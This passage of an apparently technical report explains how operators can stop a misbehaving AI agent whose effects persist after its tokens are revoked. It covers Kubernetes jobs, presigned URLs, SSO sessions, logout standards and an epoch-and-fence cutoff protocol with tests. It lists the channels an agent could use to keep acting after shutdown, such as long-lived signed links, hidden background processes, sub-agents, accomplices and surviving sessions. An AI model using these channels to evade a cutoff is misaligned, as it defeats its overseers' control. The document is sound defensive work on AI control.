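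Jobs and machines the agent launched can launch others. If a program in the agent's Job asks Kubernetes to create a second Job, the second doesn't automatically get a reference to the first, and deleting the first leaves the second running. But the program's token contains the name of its Pod, so an audit log can show which Pod made the request. The operator has to search for anything launched by each machine or Pod they find, until they find nothing new.

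### Limiting which roles an agent can pass

An administrator can reduce this work by limiting what the agent may launch. On AWS, the permission to pass a role can name the roles the agent may pass and the services that may receive them. For instance, a policy could let the agent pass only CopyWorker, and only to EC2. AWS advises against allowing every role, because the agent could then choose one with far more access than its own. AWS also warns that role tags are not a reliable way to control who may pass a role.

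It helps to create a role that only this agent's machines use. The operator can then deny that role every action without interrupting other work, and any machine with the role probably came from the agent.

These limits apply when the agent sets up something new. If the agent is allowed to change the code of an existing cloud function, it can use that function's role without passing a role. An administrator has to restrict the permission to change code separately.

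Kubernetes has no equivalent check by default. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone allowed to create workloads in a namespace can run them under any service account there. An administrator can stop Kubernetes from giving Pods a token automatically, but whoever creates a Pod can override that setting.

The recommended protection is to put work that needs different levels of trust in separate namespaces. If an agent has its own namespace, containing only service accounts with limited permissions, it can't use a more powerful account from another namespace. The operator also knows where to find the agent's Jobs and CronJobs, and can delete the whole namespace if there is no time to sort through them.

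## Do links the agent has handed out keep working?

At 13:50 the agent created a download link for a file of customer records and set it to expire after seven days. It could have emailed the link, posted it in a chat or passed it to another program. Anyone who has the link can download the file without an account, so revoking the agent's tokens at 14:00 doesn't necessarily stop them. How long the link keeps working depends on the credential the agent used to sign it.

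Cloud storage services provide links called presigned URLs, which let a company share a file with someone who has no account. Baker (2025), in *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs*, describes them as requests that someone signs in advance and the service accepts until a set time. The agent's software writes a description of one operation, such as reading a particular file, adds an expiry time and signs both. The result is a web address that works as a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it.

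A link can also let its holder change files. If someone uploads a file through a link to S3, AWS's storage service, it replaces any file already stored under the same name, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*. The holder can use the link repeatedly until it expires, so an outsider could keep overwriting a file after the operator has cut off the agent.

### What a link contains

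Google Cloud's *Signed URLs* gives an example from 2018 that let anyone read one picture for 15 minutes. It consists of the file's address followed by several fields:

| Part | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | cat.jpeg in example-bucket | Identifies the file and the bucket, or storage area, that holds it |
| Algorithm | GOOG4-RSA-SHA256 | Identifies the signing method |
| Credential | A service account's email address, with a date and region | Identifies the account that signed the link |
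| Date | 26 October 2018, 18:13:09 UTC | Sets the time when the link starts working |
| Expires | 900 | Sets the lifetime in seconds |
| Signed headers | host | Lists the details that the request must include |
| Signature | A long string of letters and digits | Lets the service detect any change to the rest |

When someone uses the link, the storage service broadly does the following:

1. It reconstructs the description of the operation from the request.
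2. It checks the signature against the signer's key.
3. It checks that the link has not expired.
4. It checks that the account behind the signature may perform the operation.

Google's signer uses a private key, and Google checks the signature with the matching public key, according to an incident report (Google Cloud, 2015). If the holder changes the link's lifetime from 900 seconds to 9,000, the signature no longer matches and the service refuses the request. The signature also covers the type of request, so nobody can use a download link to upload a file.

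The service checks the key and account that signed the link, not the OAuth tokens that the operator revoked.

### AWS: links that expire with their credential

A program can give an S3 link a lifetime of up to seven days, though AWS's web console allows only 12 hours. The link stops working earlier if the credential that signed it expires, or if someone revokes, deletes or deactivates that credential. If the agent signs a link at time *b* with a lifetime *L*, the credential expires at time *k*, and the operator intervenes at time *r* without disabling the credential, the residual window is:

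*W* = min(*b* + *L*, *k*) − *r*

If the agent signed its link during a one-hour role session that began at 13:20, the link stops working at 14:20 despite its seven-day expiry time, so the window is 20 minutes. If the agent signed the link with an IAM user's long-lived access key instead, the window is six days, 23 hours and 50 minutes.

AWS also limits a link to what its signer is allowed to do, so removing the signer's permission to read the file blocks the link. Denying a role's old sessions should block the links those sessions signed. But if someone restores the permission before the link expires, the link could start working again.

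### Azure: three ways to sign

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, calls its version a shared access signature, or SAS. A SAS can cover one file or a whole container, Azure's term for a named group of files. It can also let its holder delete files.

The signer of a SAS can use the account key, a long-lived secret that controls a whole storage account. To do so, the signer needs either the key itself or permission to look it up, according to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET*. The signer usually writes the expiry time into the link. Azure once limited such links to one hour, but newer versions allow much later expiry times.

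The only way to revoke this kind of link immediately is to regenerate the account key, according to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS*. Every program that uses the key then fails until someone gives it the new key or the account's other valid key. An operator can avoid much of the disruption by moving legitimate programs to the other key first, but the agent's link keeps working in the meantime. If the agent could look up both keys, the operator has to regenerate both.

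A stored access policy makes revocation less disruptive. The policy is a record on the container that can hold a link's expiry time and permissions, and the link refers to it by name. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* explains that Azure looks up the policy at each request. Deleting the policy stops every link that refers to it without affecting other access to the storage account. Renaming the policy or setting its expiry time in the past also stops those links. Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy* says that an update may take up to 30 seconds to take effect.

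If someone later creates a policy with the same name as the deleted one, the old links become valid again unless they have their own expiry time that has passed. A colleague who restores a supplier's access this way could also restore the agent's link. A policy also has no effect on links that don't refer to it, and an agent with the account key can sign that kind of link too.

Microsoft recommends a third method, the user delegation SAS, which doesn't use the account key. As Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains, the agent presents an OAuth token to Azure and receives a user delegation key, which is valid for up to seven days. It can then sign any number of links with that key. The key is independent of the token, so revoking the token at 14:00 doesn't disable existing links or stop the agent from signing new ones.

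The operator can stop these links in two ways:

- Revoking the delegation keys is the quickest method. In Microsoft's sample code, the command identifies only the storage account, not a link or user, so it appears to stop everyone's user delegation links for that account.
- Removing the signer's role stops the links because Azure checks the signer's permissions whenever someone uses one. Anything else that relies on the role also loses access.

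Azure caches both keys and roles, so changes to either may take effect late. The operator must also prevent the agent from requesting another delegation key.

Microsoft's page on stored access policies instead advises revoking the credentials that the signer used to get the delegation key. An operator shouldn't rely on this alone, because the key doesn't depend on the token.

### Google Cloud: who holds the signing key?

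Google Cloud's signed URLs last up to seven days, or until someone replaces the signing key. An agent can sign a link with a service-account key it holds, or ask Google to sign it through the signBlob method.

If the agent holds the key, the operator can disable and later delete it. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* says that nobody can use a disabled key to authenticate to Google's services, but it doesn't mention signed URLs. An operator who has only disabled the key should therefore check whether an old link still works.

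With signBlob, Google holds the key and replaces it regularly. According to Google Cloud's *Create signatures*, a link set to last more than 12 hours works for at least 12 but may stop before its expiry time. The agent's link from 13:50 would normally work until at least 01:50 the next morning and might last the full week.

To stop that link sooner, the operator can remove the service account's access to the file. This should work because the account needs permission for whatever the link does. Google Cloud's guide to compromised credentials also suggests disabling the account, which immediately cuts off every program that uses it, or denying it selected permissions.

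The guide recommends waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, so that any stolen access tokens expire. A seven-day link could outlast this wait and start working again when the account is re-enabled. The operator should either replace the signing key before re-enabling the account, if the company controls the key, or keep the account's access to the file blocked until the link expires.

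### What else each revocation breaks

| What signed the link | Longest lifetime | What stops it early | What else this breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | 7 days | Deactivating the key | Every program and link that uses the key |
| AWS role session | Until the session ends, at most 12 hours | Denying the role's old sessions | Colleagues' sessions in the same role |
| Azure account key, without a policy | No fixed limit | Regenerating the account key | Every program and link that uses the key |
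| Azure account key, with a stored access policy | Depends on the policy or link | Deleting the policy | Other links that refer to the policy |
| Azure user delegation key | 7 days | Revoking the delegation keys | Apparently all user delegation links for the storage account |
| Google service-account key held by the agent | 7 days | Replacing the key | Every program and link that uses the old key |
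| Google's signBlob | 7 days, though Google may replace the key after 12 hours | Removing the service account's access to the file | Every program that reads the file through that account |

According to Google Cloud, a configuration error in August 2015 left some customers' accounts with expired signing keys, which caused all signed URLs from those accounts to fail. The error affected about 18% of the projects that used signed URLs, and most of the failures occurred over about three hours. Other storage functions kept working. Replacing a signing key can similarly cut off customers who rely on links from the same account.

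Administrators can limit this damage by giving each agent a separate signing account. The operator can then disable that account without breaking anyone else's links.

### Transfers already under way

A download can finish after its link expires, because S3 checks the expiry time only when the request arrives. For example, if a link expires at 14:20 and someone starts downloading a 90-gigabyte file at 14:19, the download takes two hours at 100 megabits per second and finishes at 16:19. If the connection drops after 14:20, the download can't be restarted with that link. AWS describes this behaviour for expiry. A download probably also continues if the credential is revoked partway through, because the request has already passed its check.

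Revoking a signed URL may not stop a resumable upload to Google Cloud, which is an upload that can continue after an interruption. When the upload starts, the service returns a second address, called a session URI, and later requests use that address instead of the signed URL. Anyone who has the session URI can send data.

### Share links in document and file services

Services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Dropbox let users share a document or folder through a link. The link is usually a setting that the service stores with the file, not a signed request. The agent needs access to create the link, but ending its session or revoking its tokens afterwards leaves the link in place.

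Share links often have no expiry date unless a user or administrator sets one. To stop one, the operator has to delete it or restrict the file to named people. Anyone else who relies on the same link also loses access. If the agent shared a folder, the link generally covers files that people add later, including after the operator intervenes. The agent may also have invited an outside person by email address, and deleting the public link doesn't remove that person's access.

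Share links are easier to find than presigned URLs because the service has a record of them. Administrators can usually search an audit log for files the agent shared. Before an agent starts work, they can often also ban public links or require links to have an expiry date.

### Why presigned links are hard to list

An agent can sign a URL on its own machine without contacting the storage service, so the service has no record of the link until someone uses it. On Azure, the agent must request a user delegation key, but the record of that request doesn't show how many links the agent signed with the key. The agent's logs may contain some of the links, but a misbehaving agent could have made others in a background process.

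On Azure, a link that fails when the operator tests it may work later, because the signer can set a start time. A link that fails at 14:10 could start working at midnight if its signing key is still valid. Disabling the credential that signed the links is safer than testing them, because it stops all of those links, including any the operator hasn't found, and prevents the agent from signing more with that credential.

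### Limiting links in advance

The simplest protection is to make links expire quickly, and many uses need only a short lifetime. For example, links in one of AWS's own file-processing services expire after 61 seconds by default. But the agent normally chooses the lifetime when it signs a link, so the storage service has to enforce the limit. AWS provides a sample policy that makes a bucket refuse any presigned URL whose signature is more than ten minutes old.

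Such a policy can also help in an emergency. If the operator applied it at 14:00, it would stop the link from 13:50 as soon as it took effect, even if nobody knew the link existed. It would also stop legitimate links more than ten minutes old. An agent that still had its signing credential could keep making new links.

To prevent that, administrators can keep the signing key in a separate service and make the agent request each link from it. Microsoft describes a service that checks the user's permission, creates the SAS, logs it and returns it. The service can put the same identifier in its log and in the link, so an operator can match each link to its later use in the storage logs. Blocking the agent at this service stops it from getting new links, but old links keep working until they expire or are revoked.

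The signing service could use a separate stored access policy for each agent, so that an operator could cancel one agent's links without affecting the others. Azure allows only five policies per container, so a sixth agent would need a different container or a shared policy.

Network restrictions can stop outsiders from using a link. On AWS, an administrator can set a rule on either the signer or the bucket that requires requests to come from the company's network. A rule on the bucket also blocks legitimate outside users. Azure lets the signer write a range of permitted network addresses into the link, but a misbehaving agent could leave it out, so the administrator needs to restrict access to the storage account itself.

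Azure is also testing links that only one named person or program can use. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a preview in which the recipient has to sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, so forwarding the link doesn't give anyone else access. However, the signer chooses the recipient, so an agent that signs its own links could still name an accomplice or create an ordinary link.

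## Does disabling the agent at the identity provider end its application sessions?

At 13:00 the agent began an eight-hour session in a business application, which it uses through a browser as an employee would. It signed in through the company's identity provider, a service that checks users' identities for many applications. Suppose the operator also disables the agent's account at the identity provider at 14:00. The agent can no longer sign in there, but the business application may let it keep working until 21:00.

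### Two sessions from one sign-in

With single sign-on, a user signs in once at the identity provider and can then open many applications without giving each one a password. The agent's sign-in went as follows:

1. The agent's browser opened the application, which redirected it to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider checked the agent's login and started its own session with the browser.
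3. The identity provider sent the browser back to the application with a signed statement identifying the agent's account.
4. The application checked the statement, started a separate session and gave the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request.

After sign-in, the application needs only its own cookie, which usually works as a bearer token. Microsoft describes this arrangement for its identity service, Entra ID. A browser user receives one session token from Entra and another from the application, and Entra can't directly revoke the application's token. Entra checks the user again only when the application sends the browser back to it, which some applications may never do while their own session is valid.

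| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The agent signs in to the business application | The application starts an eight-hour session |
| 14:00 | The operator disables the agent's account | The identity provider refuses new sign-ins |
| 14:05 | The agent tries to open a second application | The identity provider refuses to vouch for it |
| 14:10 | The agent exports records from the first application | The application accepts its cookie |
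| 21:00 | The session expires | The application sends the agent back to the identity provider, which refuses it |

If the application's session expires at time *s*, the application next sends the browser back at time *q*, and the operator disables the account at time *r*, the residual window is:

*W* = min(*s*, *q*) − *r*

In the session above, the agent keeps its access for seven hours after being disabled if the application never sends the browser back to the identity provider. If the application did so every two hours, the agent would lose access at 15:00. Some applications extend a session with each use, so an active agent could stay signed in indefinitely.

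Disabling the account may not even prevent a new sign-in. Some applications also accept their own passwords, and an agent that has one can bypass the identity provider.

### What Microsoft tells administrators to do

Microsoft advises administrators in an emergency to disable the user's account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable its registered devices. The command Revoke-MgUserSignInSession revokes the refresh tokens but doesn't end the sessions that applications have created. Applications that use access tokens instead of cookies can continue until those tokens expire, which takes up to an hour by default.

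An application can end its sessions if it receives notice that the account is disabled. Companies often use provisioning software to copy account changes from the identity provider to their applications. Microsoft's version typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, so the business application might receive the change by about 14:40. It will end the user's open sessions only if it is configured to do that as well as block new ones. Some applications also support continuous access evaluation, which lets administrators revoke access in near real time.

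### Logout messages

Several standards let an identity provider tell applications to end a user's access. SAML and OpenID Connect, both widely used for single sign-on, have their own logout procedures. Global Token Revocation is a separate proposal that works with either.

| Mechanism | Who must support it | What it ends | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAML single logout | The identity provider and each application | Sessions | Whether each application confirmed the logout |
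| OpenID Connect front-channel logout | The identity provider, each application and the user's browser | Sessions in that browser | Nothing, because the standard defines no reply |
| OpenID Connect back-channel logout | The identity provider and each application | Sessions and some refresh tokens | Whether each application reported success |
| Global Token Revocation | The sender and each application's token issuer | Refresh tokens, and access tokens where possible | That revocation has begun |

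An application that supports none of these keeps its session open until it expires or an administrator ends it in the application itself.

### SAML single logout

The standards organisation OASIS (2005) designed single logout to end all the sessions that came from one sign-in. The identity provider sends a logout request to each application that accepted the sign-in. Each application ends its session and replies, and the identity provider ends its own session. An administrator can start the process, and the request can include this as the reason for the logout.

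An application must obey a valid logout request from the identity provider. The request also applies to a signed sign-in statement that arrives later, so a delayed sign-in can't start a new session. But OASIS only recommends that the identity provider contact every application, and the provider can't reach applications that don't support the logout protocol.

When one application asks the identity provider to log a user out everywhere, the main status in the reply covers only the identity provider's own session. A second code, PartialLogout, means that some applications didn't confirm the logout. Software that reads only the main status could therefore report success while the agent is still working in the business application.

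The identity provider can send these requests directly to the applications or through the user's browser, which some applications need because they can find a session only by its cookie. The browser route works badly when an administrator wants to end someone else's sessions. Shibboleth's *SLOIssues*, a page by the developers of an open-source single sign-on program, explains that the requests then go through the administrator's browser, which doesn't have the user's cookie, so applications that rely on it can't tell which session to end. The process can also stop if one application fails to respond, leaving the rest without a request.

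Direct requests avoid the broken chain but don't carry the cookie, so each application has to keep an index of its sessions to find the right one from the identifiers in the request. According to the Shibboleth page, many developers were unwilling to do this work. The page covers an old version of the program, but any application that can't find its sessions without the cookie has the same problem.

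### OpenID Connect's two methods

*OpenID Connect Front-Channel Logout 1.0* (Jones, 2022) defines a logout method that uses the browser. The identity provider shows a page with a frame for each application. Each frame loads that application's logout address, and the application clears its cookie and other stored login data.

This suits a person who clicks "log out", but an agent that controls its own browser can avoid loading the page. The method can also fail when the browser loads the page, because many browsers restrict content from other sites to prevent tracking, and an application's frame may not have access to its own cookie. Jones recommends that developers detect this and warn the user if possible.

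*OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) defines a method in which the identity provider sends a signed message directly to each application, without going through the browser. The message identifies the user, a particular session or both. If it identifies only the user, the application should end all of that user's sessions.

This is the more suitable method for stopping an agent, but it can fail in several ways:

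- Support is optional, and each application has to register an address for the messages.
- The identity provider must be able to reach that address, so an application behind a company firewall can't use the method with a public identity provider.
- The identity provider has to remember which applications the user signed in to.
- The application's developers have to write their own code for finding and ending the session.

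The application replies with a success code or an error. It also returns the success code if the user was already logged out, so the code doesn't show that the application ended a session.

Back-channel logout may also leave the application with a working refresh token. In OpenID Connect, the offline_access permission lets an application keep its access when the user isn't present. Jones and Bradley say that logout normally should not revoke refresh tokens issued with this permission. That is sensible when a person closes a browser and expects a nightly backup to continue. But an agent designed to work unattended is likely to have such a token, so it could lose its browser session and continue through the application's API.

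### Global Token Revocation

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a command for revoking all of a user's tokens at an application. The latest version, 06, is dated 24 February 2026 and expired in August 2026. It was an individual proposal with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but some products support it.

The standard revocation request that Lodderstedt and colleagues defined comes from the client and contains the token. Parecki's command comes from an identity provider or security tool and contains an identifier for the user, such as an email address. The operator therefore doesn't need to find the agent's tokens. The application's issuer must then:

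- revoke all the user's refresh tokens, including those with the offline_access permission;
- require the user to sign in again before it issues new tokens.

The issuer should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki doesn't require this because self-contained tokens may be impossible to invalidate. Parecki expects the user to be logged out of all devices, but doesn't list ending browser sessions as a separate requirement. An operator should therefore check whether an application's version of the command also cancels its cookies.

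Unlike the older standard, the draft has the issuer return an error if it doesn't recognise the user, which helps an operator who has entered the wrong email address.

A success code means that the issuer has accepted the command and begun the revocation. Some tokens may still work when the operator receives the code, and the issuer can return it without revoking any access tokens. Parecki suggests that the issuer send an optional second message when it has revoked everything. Without that message, the operator has to check the application to find out whether the agent has lost access.

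The command also creates a risk, because anyone who can send it can log other people out. Parecki recommends giving the sender a credential that can only send this command and limiting which users it can log out.

Okta, an identity company where Parecki works, uses the command in a feature called Universal Logout. According to Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps*, an ordinary SAML or OpenID Connect application has to support both the command and a particular method of authenticating it, or the logout fails. Results vary between products:

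- Auth0's *Global Token Revocation* describes an implementation that revokes session cookies and refresh tokens but not access tokens.
- Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* lists Microsoft 365 and several other Microsoft products as having only partial support. Okta can revoke their refresh tokens, but a session may continue until the existing access tokens expire.

### Ending a session or removing the agent

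An agent's accounts and permissions may remain even after every application ends its session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. If only the session has ended, other systems may still trust the agent's registration, and someone could use that registration again later.

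South recommends treating an agent's removal like an employee's departure. The company deletes the agent's identity at the identity provider, ideally through SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across applications. The identity provider then notifies the other systems, which remove the agent from their access lists. Administrators also transfer or shut down anything the agent owned. An experimental extension to SCIM would give agents their own type of record.

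An operator needs both revocation and de-provisioning, because each can leave something behind:

| What the operator does | The open session | A new sign-in | The account's permissions in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the session in the application | Ends | The application allows it | Remain |
| Disables the account at the identity provider | Can continue | The identity provider refuses it | Remain |
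| Deletes the account in the application | Ends if the application checks for deleted accounts | Usually fails | Usually disappear |

As with database connections, the operator should block new sign-ins first, here by disabling the account at the identity provider, and then end the agent's session in each application. The identity provider's sign-in log usually shows which applications to check. The operator can wait to delete the account until investigators have found what it created, because in some applications deleting an account also deletes or reassigns the user's files and records.

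South's paper offers recommendations rather than test results, and describes revocation across chains of agents as largely unsolved. One proposed improvement, OpenID Provider Commands, would let an identity provider order an application to end a particular account's session.

### When the agent works in a person's session

People also let agents work in a browser where the person has already signed in, instead of giving the agent its own account. The application then receives requests with the person's cookie, whether the person or the agent made them. South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent's requests from the person's.

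| How the agent signs in | Can the operator end only the agent's session? |
|---|---|
| It uses the person's browser | No, because both use the same cookie |
| It uses a separate browser but signs in as the person | Yes, if the identity provider and application can identify individual sessions |
| It uses its own account | Yes |

If an agent shares a browser with a person, ending the session logs the person out too. Disabling the account locks them out of every application that uses the identity provider, and Global Token Revocation applies to all of their devices. An operator might hesitate to lock out a doctor or a customer-service worker in the middle of a shift.

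The interruption may also achieve little, because the agent's software can use the new session if it is still running when the person signs back in. The operator has to stop or disconnect that software before then.

A separate browser gives the agent its own cookie, so back-channel logout can end the agent's session without ending the person's. The operator also has to end that browser's session at the identity provider, or the agent could reopen the application and get a new session without entering a password. If the agent knows the person's password, the operator has to change that too.

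South recommends replacing this kind of impersonation with delegation, in which access tokens name both the agent and the person. An application could then refuse the agent's requests while accepting the person's. To do this, the application must read both identities and apply separate rules to each. Delegation doesn't help when an agent clicks through a website in the person's session.

For browser agents, South points to Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, so a website could block that platform's requests without logging the person out, though this might also block other people's agents on the same platform. If an agent could send unsigned requests from the person's browser, those requests would still look like the person's own.

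## What must a cutoff include to halt the agent's effects?

After the revocation at 14:00, nine carriers remain, and each must be closed with a different action. The order matters because some carriers can create new ones while the operator is closing others. The operator may not know about all of them. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for this situation, where an agent's work has spread across several systems.

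The protocol withdraws one grant, the original permission from which the agent's tokens, jobs and messages get their authority. Each grant has a version number, or epoch, like the access rules in Santos-Grueiro's repair for Kafka. If the migration agent works under epoch 7, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The issuer retires epoch 7. It stops creating, passing on or enlarging any authority under that number.
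2. Every resource installs a fence and refuses further work under epoch 7.
3. Each system lists the carriers that depend on epoch 7 and closes them.
4. The systems account for every message that was on its way between them when the epoch ended.
5. Work that the agent shared with others continues only if a separate grant covers it.
6. A checking program compares the evidence from all the systems and gives a verdict.

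The issuer has to retire the epoch first, because until then the agent could start a new sub-agent for each one the operator finds. After that, no new authority can be created under epoch 7, although a message already in transit can still start a task when it arrives. The issuer records the retirement, the systems to check and the messages in transit as a single entry, so a crash can't leave the step half done.

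### Fences and messages in transit

After the issuer retires an epoch, a carrier that already has the epoch's authority can keep using it at each resource until that resource installs its fence, and the fences can't all appear at the same moment. Suppose the issuer retires epoch 7 at 14:00:00 and the database installs its fence at 14:00:04. A write under epoch 7 that the database accepts at 14:00:02 goes ahead, but one that arrives at 14:00:05 fails. The residual window is four seconds at this database and longer at any resource that installs its fence later.

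The database uses the order of entries in its own log to decide which writes came before the fence, so the systems don't need synchronised clocks. It issues a receipt for each write that it accepted before the fence but had not finished when the epoch ended, and for each write that it accepted between the end of the epoch and the fence. The receipt names the operation, its effect and its place in the log, so the operator can see exactly what got through.

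Messages need separate treatment because a tool server could truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and a worker that it has received nothing, while a task is in transit between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier and require one recorded outcome for it: a listed carrier accepted the message, a fence refused it, or it passed an enforced deadline.

Comparing message identifiers can reveal a missing message that a count would not. If the server sends messages 101, 102 and 103, and the worker receives 101 once and 103 twice, both sides count three, but the identifiers show that 102 is missing.

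### Work that several agents share

Suppose the tool server runs an hourly job that copies new invoices, and both the migration agent and the finance team's reporting agent have permission to run it. A cutoff that closed every carrier the migration agent has used, including this job, would also stop the copying for the finance team. If the cutoff left the job alone, it would keep running under the migration agent's withdrawn grant.

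Zhu and Wang's solution, which they call rebinding, is to switch the job to the finance team's grant. The system checks that this grant is current and sufficient, then makes the switch in one indivisible step. The job must stay exactly the same, with no wider effects. The finance team's permission doesn't protect the job until the switch is complete, and anything the job has started needs its own switch. If the job required both grants from the beginning, it must stop when either ends.

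Rebinding switches a job from one grant to another. Like VERA, the rule for deciding which agents keep their access, it preserves work that has a second source of authority. It also records when the switch happened. Both are weak when the first agent has misled a helper, so an operator who suspects this should stop the job instead of switching it.

### Leases and fencing tokens

The protocol builds on two older ideas from distributed computing. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across machines. A lease gives its holder a right for a fixed time. When another machine tries to change the file, the server requests the holder's approval, and if the holder doesn't respond, the server waits for the lease to expire. With a ten-second lease, a crashed holder can block changes for at most ten seconds, plus an allowance for clock errors.

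A program can still act after its lease has expired. Suppose program A gets a 60-second lease at 13:59:00. At 13:59:55 it checks that the lease is still valid, then freezes for 20 seconds. It resumes at 14:00:15 and sends its write, 15 seconds after the lease expired.

Fencing tokens solve this problem. Unlike the other tokens discussed so far, a fencing token is only a number, which increases each time a program gets the lease. The program sends the number with every write, and the resource rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received.

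| Time | Event | Highest number the resource has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59:00 | Program A gets the lease with number 7 | 6 |
| 14:00:05 | Program B gets the next lease with number 8 | 6 |
| 14:00:10 | B sends a write with number 8, and the resource accepts it | 8 |
| 14:00:15 | A sends its late write with number 7, and the resource refuses it | 8 |

The refusal depends on B writing first. If B had waited until 14:00:20, the resource would have accepted A's write at 14:00:15, because it would not yet have received a number above 6.

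This matters for revocation because an operator who stops an agent may have no successor ready to send a higher number. Zhu and Wang's fence therefore sets the minimum directly, so the resource refuses anything below epoch 8 even if nobody ever works under epoch 8. Retiring epoch 7 doesn't itself grant anyone new permission.

The protocol also accepts expiry as evidence that a carrier has closed, but only with a trusted clock and a known limit on clock errors.

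### The three verdicts

At the end, the checking program returns one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: every system has reported, every fence is in place, and nothing can produce a new effect under epoch 7.
- Not quiescent: the program has found something that still can, such as a running job or a message with no recorded outcome.
- Indeterminate: the program has found no live carrier, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

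If one system reports a running job and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one known carrier is enough for that verdict. Waiting never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent", so an "indeterminate" verdict stays the same even if a system doesn't answer for a week.

With some outside services, it may never be possible to confirm that no work remains. If a service offers no fence, no enforced expiry and no reliable way to ask about remaining work, it can look the same whether or not it has a hidden task. Zhu and Wang show that no checker limited to that evidence can always tell the two cases apart.

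A "quiescent" verdict applies only to the grant that the operator withdrew. The machines may still be busy with work under other grants.

### The late-effect tests

Zhu and Wang wrote a program that follows the protocol and ran it on 17 test cases. Seven concerned late effects, including the cancellation tests in which a worker acknowledged a request to stop and then attempted its action anyway.

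| What the researchers did before the late action arrived | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant's epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Retired the epoch, installed a fence and restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| Retired the epoch and installed a fence while another process held an older copy of the records | 1 | Refused |

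The first three rows are the most informative because the worker had scheduled the same action before the researchers intervened. Retiring the epoch prevented new authority but didn't affect that action, which only the fence stopped. The researchers didn't test revoking an actual OAuth token, but retiring an epoch is similar because both change a record at the issuer.

The other ten cases tested the protocol's decisions and record-keeping. In one, the program moved some work to a second grant and let it continue. In another, it refused work that needed two grants but came with only one. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 falsified records, even though the researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally expose a change.

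The tests were small and ran locally, without a network or a real cloud service, and each effect was only an entry in a file. The researchers had also set the expected results in advance. The runs therefore confirm that the program follows its rules and that the rules stop this kind of late effect. They don't show whether existing services can supply the fences and records, or how long a cutoff would take in a real company.

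### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong if certain conditions hold. Their nine safety assumptions amount to the following:

- All new authority passes through the issuer, which checks the epoch.
- Every carrier records which grant it is using.
- The list of systems includes everything the agent's work can reach.
- Every resource has a fence at its last decision point, and no effect can bypass it.
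- Every message between systems has a unique identifier and exactly one recorded outcome.
- Shared work changes from one grant to another in a single step.
- Nobody can forge the records, and they survive crashes.

The proof that the protocol eventually finishes also assumes that every system will respond and that the agent's remaining work is finite. If these assumptions fail, the operator may never get a final answer, but still won't get a false one.

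The migration example violates several of the safety assumptions. The cloud service created the API key at 13:20 without checking with the OAuth issuer, and the key has no epoch. The background process holds copied credentials and no record of the grant behind them. To use the protocol as written, a company would have to connect each service through an adapter that supplies the missing checks and evidence.

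Some existing controls come close to a fence. AWS, for example, can block new requests from sessions that began before a chosen time, using the issue time much as the protocol uses an epoch. This doesn't cancel requests that AWS has already accepted.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture that could supply some of the missing records. When one agent delegates work to another, the delegation has a parent, a scope, an expiry time and rules for revocation. Its identifier stays attached to the work, so an operator could trace an action back to the original instruction. Sharma and Shah point out that an ordinary log may contain every call without showing which delegation allowed it.

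The proposal separates decisions about authority from the management of running agents. It could also turn a delegation's limits into restrictions that Linux enforces on processes, files and network connections. Zhu and Wang specify what to do with records of this kind, in what order, and what counts as proof, assuming the records already exist. Sharma and Shah leave protocol details to later specifications and report no test results, so a company would still need to work out how a revocation reaches each resource.

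### The 14:00 example as a timeline

An operator without Zhu and Wang's protocol can approximate it with ordinary controls if they have a complete list of the agent's carriers, have administrator rights on every system, and have checked that no task will start when the agent stops.

At 14:00 the operator revokes the agent's tokens, disables its account, and blocks it from logging in to the database or starting new cloud sessions. These steps correspond to retiring the epoch. The operator then closes the nine carriers. The times in the table are invented, and the revocation-only column assumes the operator revoked only the agent's own tokens.

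| Closed at | Carrier | Action that closes it | Window with revocation alone | Window with the full cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | Write request from 13:59:59 | Activate a fence at the database | Until the database finishes the request | At most 1 minute |
| 14:01 | Sub-agent's token | Revoke it and make every resource refuse it | 45 minutes | 1 minute |
| 14:02 | Database connection | Terminate the session | 4 hours, if it stays open until the migration ends | 2 minutes |
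| 14:03 | API key | Deactivate it | No limit | 3 minutes |
| 14:04 | Background process | Kill its container and deny its cloud session | 30 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 14:06 | Tool server's refresh token | Remove the agent's tasks, schedules and webhooks, or revoke the server's tokens if that fails | No fixed limit | 6 minutes |
| 14:08 | Batch job | Remove anything that would restart it, stop the machine and deny its role | 5 hours | 8 minutes |
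| 14:09 | Download link | Deactivate the long-lived key that signed it | 6 days, 23 hours and 50 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 14:10 | Application session | End it in the application | 7 hours | 10 minutes |

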